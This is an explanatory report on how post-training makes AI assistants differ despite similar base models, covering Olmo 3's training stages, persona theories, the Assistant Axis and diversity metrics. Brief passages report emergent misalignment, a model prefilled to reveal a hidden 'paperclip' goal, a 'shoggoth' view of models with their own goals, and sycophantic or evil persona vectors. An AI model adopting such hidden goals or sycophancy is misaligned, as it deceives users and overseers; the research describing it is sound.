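# How much post-training makes AI assistants differ when their base models are similar

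## Base models, post-training and the two kinds of diversity

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain a model on a vast body of text. The resulting base model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, turns the base model into an assistant that responds to requests, keeps to a certain tone and declines some tasks.

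Users find AI assistants different enough to have favorites, even though developers pretrain them on much the same material, above all the public web. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture for his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert calls deliberately engineered personality a big part of why people pick the model they do. That points to post-training as the source of the differences. But developers make choices in pretraining too, and the largest companies publish little about either stage.

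### How a base model becomes an assistant

One of the fullest public records comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives these amounts for the smaller "Think" model, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and writes out its reasoning before answering.

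| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%), mathematics pages, papers, encyclopedias | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected web pages and code; synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions; some instructions and worked reasoning | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens |
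| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts paired with answers from stronger models | 2.27 million examples |
| Preference optimization | Pairs of answers, one better than the other | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Prompts whose answers a program can score | 105,000 prompts |

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a passage, and its parameters are then adjusted slightly to make the correct token more likely next time. Developers filter web text heavily before using it. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 9.7 billion after discarding spam, duplicates and anything not in English. A classifier then graded the pages for quality, and the best could appear in training up to seven times. The classifier's examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of people's conversations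 with chatbots. Because of choices like these, two companies that crawl the same web can train on rather different text, so "similar base models" means models made from similar raw material with similar methods.

Midtraining further blurs the line between pretraining and post-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the report on the previous generation of Olmo, describes it as a stage late in pretraining that introduces specialized data while the adjustments to the model's weights get smaller. In Olmo 3, synthetic instructions with answers and synthetic worked reasoning make up about 14 percent of the midtraining mix. The Olmo 3 base model has already been trained on a lot of assistant-like text before post-training begins, so a researcher who finds an assistant-like habit in it cannot assume the habit came from the open web.

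SFT continues next-token training on example answers, so the model learns to imitate whoever wrote them. In the recipe that OpenAI made standard in 2022, people wrote the examples. The Olmo 3 team took most of its examples from two Chinese reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. About 72 percent of the examples are mathematics, science and code. Two collections of ordinary conversation supply about 4 percent, and examples about safety another 4 percent, so most of the direct training in manner and refusal comes from a small part of the data. The team evidently expected the student to pick up its teachers' identity and politics as well as their skills, because it removed examples in which the teacher named another developer or the reasoning reflected Chinese political values, and added 290 prompts about Olmo's identity.

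Preference optimization trains an assistant on comparisons between answers. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the assistant toward answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the second model and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The Olmo 3 Think team used no raters. They took an answer from Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba model, as the preferred one and an answer from a version about one-fiftieth the size as the rejected one. Such pairs reflect a gap in ability, whereas pairs from human raters also reflect the raters' taste, so two developers can both report "preference optimization" and have pushed their models in quite different directions.

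Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example answers. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a program scores each, and the training signal for an answer is its score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers to a sum are right, they score 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. Each right answer gets a signal of +0.75, which raises its probability, and each wrong one gets −0.25, which lowers its probability. If all eight score the same, the signal is zero and the group has no effect on training. The program compares mathematical results with a known answer, runs tests on code, and checks whether answers follow instructions such as "use only lowercase". The name is slightly inaccurate, because about a fifth of the Olmo 3 Think prompts are general chat, where another model, Qwen3 32B, scores the answers.

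Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the post-training data of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, about 0.7 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's total training data. For SmolLM3, a small open model from the company Hugging Face, they give 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of what they class as midtraining and 37.5 billion of post-training. Post-training takes a larger share of time and computing. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days to pretrain, including midtraining, and about 9 days to post-train, and the team later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer processors. Lambert, in his online textbook, the RLHF Book, estimates that DeepSeek used about 5 percent of R1's computing for post-training,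 and he expects such shares to keep growing.

A small amount of text can still change a model's behavior a great deal. The RLHF Book gives two models the same opening words, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies "George W. Bush" and then runs on through a mention of the governor of Florida, entries that look like a news chronology, a fragment about plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from that Llama base, replies "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006," gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produce the right name, but the base model treats the words as web text to extend, while Tülu treats them as a question to answer. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico explainer for lay readers, has a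 starker example. When asked to list three causes of World War I, the base version of the French company Mistral's Ministral 3 8B responded with a page from a homework-help site, including user names and timestamps.

### Variety within a model and variety between models

People who say that post-training makes AI "less diverse" may mean within-model diversity or between-model diversity. Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers vary across repeated runs of the same prompt. Between-model diversity is how much models differ from one another in their typical behavior.

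Suppose two developers start from base models that behave identically. Each developer asks its model 100 times to suggest a pet for a small flat. The table shows the answers before post-training and three possible sets of answers afterwards.

| | Model A | Model B | Within-model diversity | Between-model diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 50 cat, 50 goldfish | 50 cat, 50 goldfish | High | None |
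| Each settles on its own answer | 100 cat | 100 goldfish | None | High |
| Both settle on one answer | 100 cat | 100 cat | None | None |
| Each acquires a leaning | 70 cat, 30 goldfish | 30 cat, 70 goldfish | Fairly high | Moderate |

In the second row, each assistant always gives the same answer, but the two assistants' answers differ. Post-training has removed all within-model diversity and created between-model diversity where there was none. Someone who studied only model A would report a collapse in diversity, while someone who pooled all 200 answers would report no change, because the total would still be 100 cats and 100 goldfish.

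Many papers discuss the loss of diversity within a single model, which they call diversity collapse or mode collapse. Their results don't show that assistants are becoming more alike, because a model that always gives the same answer may share it with every other model or with none. Only a comparison across models can tell which. Two assistants with plainly different manners may also each be very repetitive, so differences between assistants don't show that either one gives varied answers.

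Within-model diversity also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely token. At a low temperature, almost any model gives similar answers each time. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from every model they tested at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended value for their base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature for every model makes the comparison fair, but the results describe the models only at that temperature. The section on measurement covers how to quantify diversity.

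### Which behaviors

"Differ" could refer to almost anything an assistant does. The research concentrates on six kinds of behavior.

Tone is the manner of an answer. The RLHF Book gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt model tells them to practice and stop overthinking it, while a warm one first acknowledges their stress. Persona is broader. It is the character a model presents over many conversations, including its traits and apparent values. Companies shape persona on purpose. Anthropic has trained its Claude models with a constitution, a written set of principles, and OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its finished models should behave. Lambert notes that this character training was still largely missing from the public literature in mid-2026. That limits what open recipes such as Olmo 3 can reveal about commercial assistants, because outsiders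 know least about the stage that aims most directly at personality.

Stances are the positions a model states or leans toward on contested questions such as abortion or immigration. Refusals are the requests it declines. Judgment biases show up when a model evaluates something, such as when it favors the longer of two equally good essays or agrees with whatever the user seems to believe. Errors matter because, if several assistants make the same mistake, asking a second one to check the first gives little protection.

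These behaviors can change independently. Lambert shows how five versions of one model, one each further trained to be sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic, respond to a user asking where to buy steroids. Their tones differ (the sarcastic one jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talks of rivers carving stone), but all five refuse. They all start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, so the shared refusal may well come from that earlier training and is weak evidence about the base model. A single figure for "how much post-training matters" would therefore be misleading, and extending a result from one behavior to another requires new evidence.

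### Six ways of finding the source

To learn where a difference comes from, researchers can vary the base model and hold post-training fixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how text about AI in the pretraining data affects the finished model. It post-trains its base models on 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs, following the Olmo 3 recipe. Any remaining difference must come from pretraining, but the result holds only for this post-training. The study leaves out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so it doesn't show whether that stage would have removed the difference.

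The opposite approach is to train one base model in several ways. This isolates the effect of post-training but doesn't show how a different base would have responded to it. Karouzos and colleagues compare three routes from the Olmo 3 base: the Think models; the Instruct models, which answer without writing out their reasoning; and a set trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. The routes are not fully independent, because SFT for the Instruct model starts from the Think model after the Think model's own SFT.

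Cross-tuning varies both the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Fine-tuning each of three base models on each of three datasets, for example, produces nine models, and the researcher can check whether models that share a base are more alike than models that share a dataset. This is the only one of these designs that measures both influences on the same scale. The result depends on which bases and datasets are chosen, though. If the bases are nearly identical, the dataset will seem to explain all the differences between the models, and the reverse is true if the datasets are nearly identical.

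A fourth approach tries to undo post-training, usually by training the finished model further, and examines the resulting behavior. This can reveal base-model behavior that post-training suppressed but did not erase. However, it is hard to tell whether the further training recovered a behavior or taught it.

Researchers can also trace data by searching the training set for the likely origin of a behavior or testing whether the set included a given text. *WildTrace* (2026) evaluates methods for detecting post-training data. The methods are tested on models trained for the study from the Olmo 3 base through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so the correct answers are known. Tracing narrows down the possible sources of a behavior, but researchers have to retrain the model without the suspected data to show that the data caused it.

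The last method is to give finished products the same prompts and compare their responses. This is the only method that measures the differences users actually encounter, but it is the worst at explaining them, because two products differ in base model, post-training, hidden instructions and settings all at once. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release the base models, so this is often the only way outsiders can compare the assistants most people use.

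## Theories of what post-training does to a base model

A base model can continue a sermon, a forum quarrel or a bedtime story in roughly the voice of the original text, whereas an assistant has one voice by default. Theories differ on where that voice comes from. Post-training may select a character the base model could already imitate, change only the style in which the model presents its knowledge, or add something the base model lacked.

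### Choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, that a model learns to simulate characters because predicting the next token requires it. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to represent what David wants and what he would hide. Pretraining therefore produces a model that can simulate many real people, fictional characters, robots and chatbots. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to refine the model's representation of that one character. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is original. Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of characters in 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues did so in 2023.

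In the strictest version of the theory, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model assigns a 90 percent probability to the Assistant being a decent programmer and 10 percent to it being a malicious one. The decent programmer adds a security hole to code unasked 1 percent of the time, and the malicious one does so 50 percent of the time. After one training example with such a hole, the malicious programmer has a weight of 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 and the decent one 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to about 85 percent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have written it, and the probabilities would not change.

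Real models show a similar pattern. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a desire to harm humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. This broader change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Marks and colleagues also point to behavior that post-training is unlikely to have taught. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". When researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a line about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, as it often is for AIs in stories about AI takeover.

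Evidence from inside models is more direct, because researchers can compare a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) before and after post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this for Olmo 3 7B in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They prompted the model to show each trait and then its opposite, averaged the activations in each case and subtracted the opposite's average from the trait's. The result is a direction called a persona vector. Adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, strengthens the trait. Vectors that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and these early vectors still worked on the fully post-trained model.

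Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". That goes somewhat beyond their results. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Volume also matters a great deal to users. Two assistants with the same direction for sycophancy have different personalities if it is turned up in one and down in the other. In Olmo 3, preference optimization did most to weaken the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors, while SFT weakened only the impolite one.

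Two smaller results also suggest that a base model may contain a character that its ordinary output barely shows. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotion from a base model's activations as accurately as from those of its instruction-tuned version. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained with a synthetic persona scored 52.1 percent on a test of the intended values at the end of pretraining, and models pretrained without one scored 49.3 percent. That gap could easily be chance, and most of the difference emerged only after post-training.

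The theory can be tested, and *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) spells out how: if post-training selects a character the base model already knows, then questioning the base model should reveal "a lot" of the finished model's behavior, or in the strong form all of it. Marks and colleagues do not commit to the strong form. They are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an assistant does, and they describe a range of views:

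- On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.
- On the "router" view, post-training may add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even if no single character has that aim.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature, the model itself has goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons.

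They also warn that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is.

### Teaching a style

An older theory concerns knowledge more than character. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named it the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training (which they call "alignment") teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, 750 of them from online forums and how-to sites, with no reinforcement learning. Across 300 test prompts, human raters judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and Claude's 46 percent. Only 13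 of the examples dealt with harmful or toxic requests, yet the model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models token by token. They had a post-trained model write an answer, then gave the base model the question and the answer up to each position and checked how highly it ranked the token that the post-trained model chose next. For Llama 2, that token was the base model's top choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. The exceptions were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and they clustered near the start of an answer. Given a prompt with three example answers and some general instructions, base models performed nearly as well as their fine-tuned counterparts, and better in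 some comparisons.

The percentages understate the importance of post-training. At every step the base model is given text that the post-trained model has already written. Once an answer begins with an apology, the base model only has to continue it, so a few changed tokens can decide whether the user gets help or a refusal. Two assistants could agree on 90% of tokens and still differ in the behavior that users notice most.

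Later work confirmed the claim about style but contradicted the claim about capabilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on increasing numbers of worked mathematics problems. Formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They also fine-tuned one copy of the model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7 percent right and the mathematics copy 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 percent of the time. This weakens the original evidence, because Zhou and colleagues also relied on judgments of which answer was better, and judges can prefer an assistant-like style to a correct answer.

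The hypothesis is better supported for safety. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the shallow part of what post-training adds and gives the base model only that part. This part accounts for much of the gain in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not for all the effects of post-training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the two sides were using different definitions. They measure how hard a task is by the length of the shortest program that, with access to the model, performs it to a given standard. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the Olmo 3 32B base model to 72.2 percent on GSM8K, which supports the hypothesis. But the 7-billion-parameter base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best performance, whereas its post-trained version hardly improved with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Post-training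 makes existing ability much easier to reach, although part of this effect may come from training data for the same test, which the Olmo 3 team had included in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested skills such as mathematics, translation and following instructions, so their figures do not show how much information it takes to set a personality.

### Building what was not there

The best argument that post-training can do more than select among characters learned in pretraining comes from game-playing systems. Silver and colleagues (2017) started from networks with random parameters and used reinforcement learning, without any human games, to reach superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go. These networks had no pretraining, so reinforcement learning must have created their goal-directed behavior. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models on a growing scale,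 and nothing in principle limits it to drawing out what the models learned in pretraining.

Marks and colleagues raise this argument against their own theory, and the evidence from language models that they cite is mixed. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles and found that they appeared to acquire abilities from scratch. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Marks and colleagues reply that reusing existing abilities is easier than learning new ones. Almost all post-training consists of conversations in which the desired responses are ones a helpful person might give, so a model that can already simulate such people can fit the data by adjusting one of these simulated people. Marks and colleagues expect post-trained models to become less like their base models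 as post-training grows. But they also say, based on impressions from working with the models rather than measurements, that the theory did not seem to predict behavior any worse during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially.

The game-playing argument is stronger for skills than for manner, because no human text contains superhuman chess but the web already contains almost any tone a company might want. Still, post-training seems to add something beyond a change of character. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide the Assistant's task, with heads for a dice calculation and tails for a script to poison a city's water supply, and stopped the text just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, even though it was completing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Over many versions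 of the test, its base model put the chance of each at around 50 percent. The preference came from post-training and spread beyond the character that was supposed to have it. Marks and colleagues note that most of the views above can explain this, for example as the Assistant's traits leaking into other voices, but it counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor of text.

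*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) questions how far the Assistant resembles a character in a story. The researchers studied Google's Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of more interpretable features. When the model played an assigned role, such as an English teacher or a dog, it kept a core of features associated with the Assistant. When it wrote a story with characters, that core was missing from the middle and later layers. However, the method exaggerates the separation because the researchers discarded features that were about equally active in every setting. They also studied a post-trained model, so the core could have come from post-training or already existed in the base model.

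### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps where the Assistant sits among other characters in three post-trained models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The study is not independent of the persona selection post, because it comes from Anthropic's research fellowship and the two share an author, Jack Lindsey.

The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and hive, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Each model answered 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. If a model played a role fully in some answers but still called itself an AI in others,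 they made a separate vector for each kind of answer.

Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions along which a set of points varies most, then showed how the roles differ. Between 4 and 19 directions captured 70 percent of the variation. The largest ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and it ordered the roles almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant lay close to the consultant end. On the other main directions it fell somewhere in the middle, and those directions were less alike across models. To get a measure that would work for any model, the team defined the Assistant Axis as

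Assistant Axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average of the vectors for fully played roles.

Steering the models away from the Assistant along this axis made them more willing to claim that they had lived a human life or had another identity. Steering them toward it made them less likely to comply with harmful requests disguised as role-play.

To test whether the axis exists before post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the matching base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore already has a meaning in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans, and post-training later adds the association with being an AI. In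 a separate test, the main directions in Gemma's base model were nearly identical to those in its post-trained version, but the base model was run on answers that the post-trained version had written, which may account for some of the match.

The three default assistants were similar but not the same. The table lists the traits whose vectors were closest to each default, and what each model tended to become when steered away from that default.

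| Model | Traits closest to the default Assistant | When steered away |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | Mostly nonhuman identities |
| Qwen 3 32B | Pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | Mostly humans, with invented birthplaces and careers |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | Human and nonhuman identities about equally |

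Lu and colleagues summarize Gemma's default as emotionally regulated, Qwen's as thoughtful and teacherly, and Llama's as warm and socially skilled. They reached these summaries by interpreting short word lists and did not check whether users would describe the models this way. They also cannot attribute the differences to post-training, because the three models have different base models.

### What the theories predict about differences between models

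If the persona selection model is right, developers who pretrain on similar text start with much the same set of characters, and the differences between their assistants depend on which characters they choose. Companies that want different characters can get very different assistants, but those that all want a helpful, knowledgeable professional will get similar ones, which is roughly what the Assistant Axis shows for Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Text about earlier chatbots also pushes assistants toward similarity, because it is now part of the pretraining data, and Marks and colleagues think it already influences the characters that newer assistants adopt. The theory also predicts that two developers who train the same narrow habit should get the same unplanned traits, because both models associate the habit with the same sort of person.

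The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that assistants with similar base models will know the same things and make many of the same mistakes, but can differ widely in tone and refusals, since a few hundred examples are enough to change those. If post-training can build new behavior, the assistants could also grow apart in skills as their developers do more reinforcement learning, or become more alike if the developers reward the same checkable answers.

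All of these theories allow a small amount of post-training to make a large difference. Ten yes-or-no choices, or ten bits, are enough to select one character from 1,024. The program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used for arithmetic problems was 4,358 bits long, enough for 435 such selections.

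## How behavioral diversity is measured

Testing these predictions requires turning text into numbers. Researchers have many ways to do this, and two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same set of answers.

### Variety in one model's answers

Counting distinct answers works when they fall into clear categories, but a plain count doesn't show how often each one appears. A model that suggests a cat 99 times and a goldfish once gives two distinct answers, the same as a model that suggests each 50 times. Ecologists account for this when counting species by computing an effective number. They take the share p of each species, add up −p × ln p over all species to get the Shannon entropy, and raise e to that power. Applied to the pet suggestions, an even split gives exactly 2 effective answers, a 70–30 split gives 1.84 and a 99–1 split gives 1.06.

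Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so researchers need a way to score how alike two texts are. Most use an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a separate model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The cosine similarity of two such lists is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The most popular measure of diversity follows directly:

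mean pairwise distance = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

With 16 answers, the average covers 120 pairs. A result near 0 means that all the answers have almost the same embedding.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), extends the ecologists' effective number to answers that are partly alike. It starts from a square table of the similarities between n answers, with every entry divided by n. The eigenvalues of that table, which measure how much of the set lies along each independent direction, add up to 1 and take the place of the species' shares:

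Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues.

Suppose a model gives two answers with a similarity of 0.8. Dividing their 2×2 similarity table by 2 gives 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, so the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.325, so the Vendi score is e^0.325 ≈ 1.38 effective answers. The score would be 1 if the answers were identical and 2 if they were completely dissimilar.

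The number of "effective answers" in a set can differ from the number of ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that one dominant answer with a few exceptions can have the same average similarity as a set of mild rephrasings. If nine of ten answers are identical and the tenth is unrelated, nine of the 45 pairs have a distance of 1 and the others 0, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.2. Ten rephrasings of a single idea, each with a similarity of 0.8 to every other, also have a mean pairwise distance of 0.2. The Vendi score distinguishes the two sets, but it gives the rephrasings 2.38 effective answers and the set with two ideas only 1.38, because small differences among many answers add up.

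Su, Wegmann and colleagues (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each series of five sets, they increased one property: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how unrelated the topics were. A good measure should rank the five sets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. They recommend Graph Entropy first, which links the texts into a network and measures its structure, and the Vendi score second. Wikipedia sentences differ greatly from 16 answers to one prompt, so the ranking may not carry over. Still, much of the evidence on post-training rests on mean pairwise distance. Karouzos and colleagues also report Vendi scores, but they compute both measures from the same embeddings and acknowledge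 that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### Different words for the same idea

Older measures look only at wording. They count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Longer texts contain more different n-grams simply because they are longer, so Karouzos and colleagues divide the number of different n-grams by the number that random drawing would produce:

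score = U / [V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)],

where U is the number of different n-grams, T the total number and V the size of the vocabulary. Ten random draws from a ten-word vocabulary would yield about 6.5 different words on average, so a ten-word text with only four different words scores 4/6.5, or about 0.61. Karouzos and colleagues average the score over runs of one to five tokens.

A model can do well on this measure while repeating the same content in different words. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the best car to get in 2023. The five answers they print are phrased differently but all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight people who answered the same question named eight different cars. Olmo 3 shows the effect on a larger scale. On a story-writing task, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for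 the finished Think model, while the mean pairwise distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Based on the n-gram score alone, post-training would seem to have made the stories more varied.

Two studies found weaknesses in n-gram measures of diversity. Tevet and Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that n-gram measures were poor at detecting differences in content. Measures based on neural networks did better, and human raters did much better than any automatic measure. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that n-gram measures work well on well-written text but lose accuracy on bad text, sometimes falling below 40 percent, because noise also produces unusual word sequences. Base models ramble more than assistants do, so n-gram scores may overstate their diversity when the two are compared.

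An embedding may place "The tax will create jobs" and "The tax will destroy jobs" close together because they share a subject and nearly all their words. To catch such contradictions, researchers use an inference classifier, a model that predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst, in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022), score a pair of responses 1 for a contradiction, 0 for a neutral pair and −1 for an implication. They also tried scoring neutral pairs as 1, and weighting each score by the classifier's confidence.

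Karouzos and colleagues use a smoother version. For each pair, they subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both directions. They then subtract the average over all pairs from 1. If the classifier gives a pair a 10 percent chance of implication and a 70 percent chance of contradiction in both directions, the pair scores 1 − (0.1 − 0.7) = 1.6. A set scores near 0 if its answers all imply one another, 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. Because the classifier was trained on single sentences, the researchers compare answers sentence by sentence, in order, so two answers that make the same points in a different order could look less alike than they are. A high score is also ambiguous. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model often contradicted itself on contested topics, and they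 could not tell whether it was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent.

### Counting answers that are worth having

Some of the variety in a model's answers can come from mistakes. Suppose a base model, prompted repeatedly for a prime number between 10 and 20, gives 11, 13, 17 and 19 but also 12, 15 and 18, while its post-trained version gives only the four primes. The number of different answers falls from seven to four, but no correct answer is lost. Counting only distinct correct answers gives four both times. Karouzos and colleagues apply the same idea to embeddings by calculating the mean pairwise distance once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones. A drop in only the first figure means the model makes fewer kinds of mistake, while a drop in the second means its correct answers have become less varied. The method needs a task with checkable answers, which rules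 out most questions of tone and opinion.

For open-ended requests, Zhang and colleagues call two answers equivalent unless a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Retelling a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as a new answer. They labeled 1,100 pairs by hand using this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. They report its accuracy as 79 percent in the main text and 71 percent in an appendix. The classifier then sorts ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts into groups of equivalent answers, and the number of groups is the model's "distinct" score.

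A second score, "utility", combines novelty with quality. A reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, rates each answer from 1 to 10. An answer equivalent to an earlier one counts as 0, and later answers count for less, because Zhang and colleagues assume that a user has only an 80 percent chance of asking for one more:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × uᵢ,

where p is 0.8, k is the number of answers and uᵢ is the rating of answer i, or 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Ten equivalent answers rated 9 have a utility of 2.0. If the second answer is new and the other eight are repeats, utility rises to 3.6. Ten distinct answers rated 9 reach the full 9.

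| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of the 20 models tested, but many were poor, so its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. Zhang and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so they can't say how much variety post-training removed.

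For the human comparison, eight of the study's authors each answered 100 prompts, and as a group they gave more varied answers than most of the models. This compares diversity between eight people with diversity among eight answers from one model. Zhang and colleagues note that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably name the same one each time, so eight different assistants would be a closer match for the group. The classifier also misses some differences between assistants, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately treat differences in tone, style and length as trivial. A blunt and a warm assistant that recommend the same car would count as equivalent.

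### How far apart two models are

The simplest way to compare models is to ask how often their answers differ. For the pet suggestions, draw two answers at random, with replacement, and record the chance that they name different animals. Doing this inside each model gives within-model diversity, and doing it for both models' answers mixed together gives the pooled figure. The difference between the two is the between-model part. Here are the four cases that the earlier pet example set out:

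| | Within each model | Between models | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both split 50–50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One always says cat, the other goldfish | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both always say cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One leans 70–30 to cat, the other to goldfish | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

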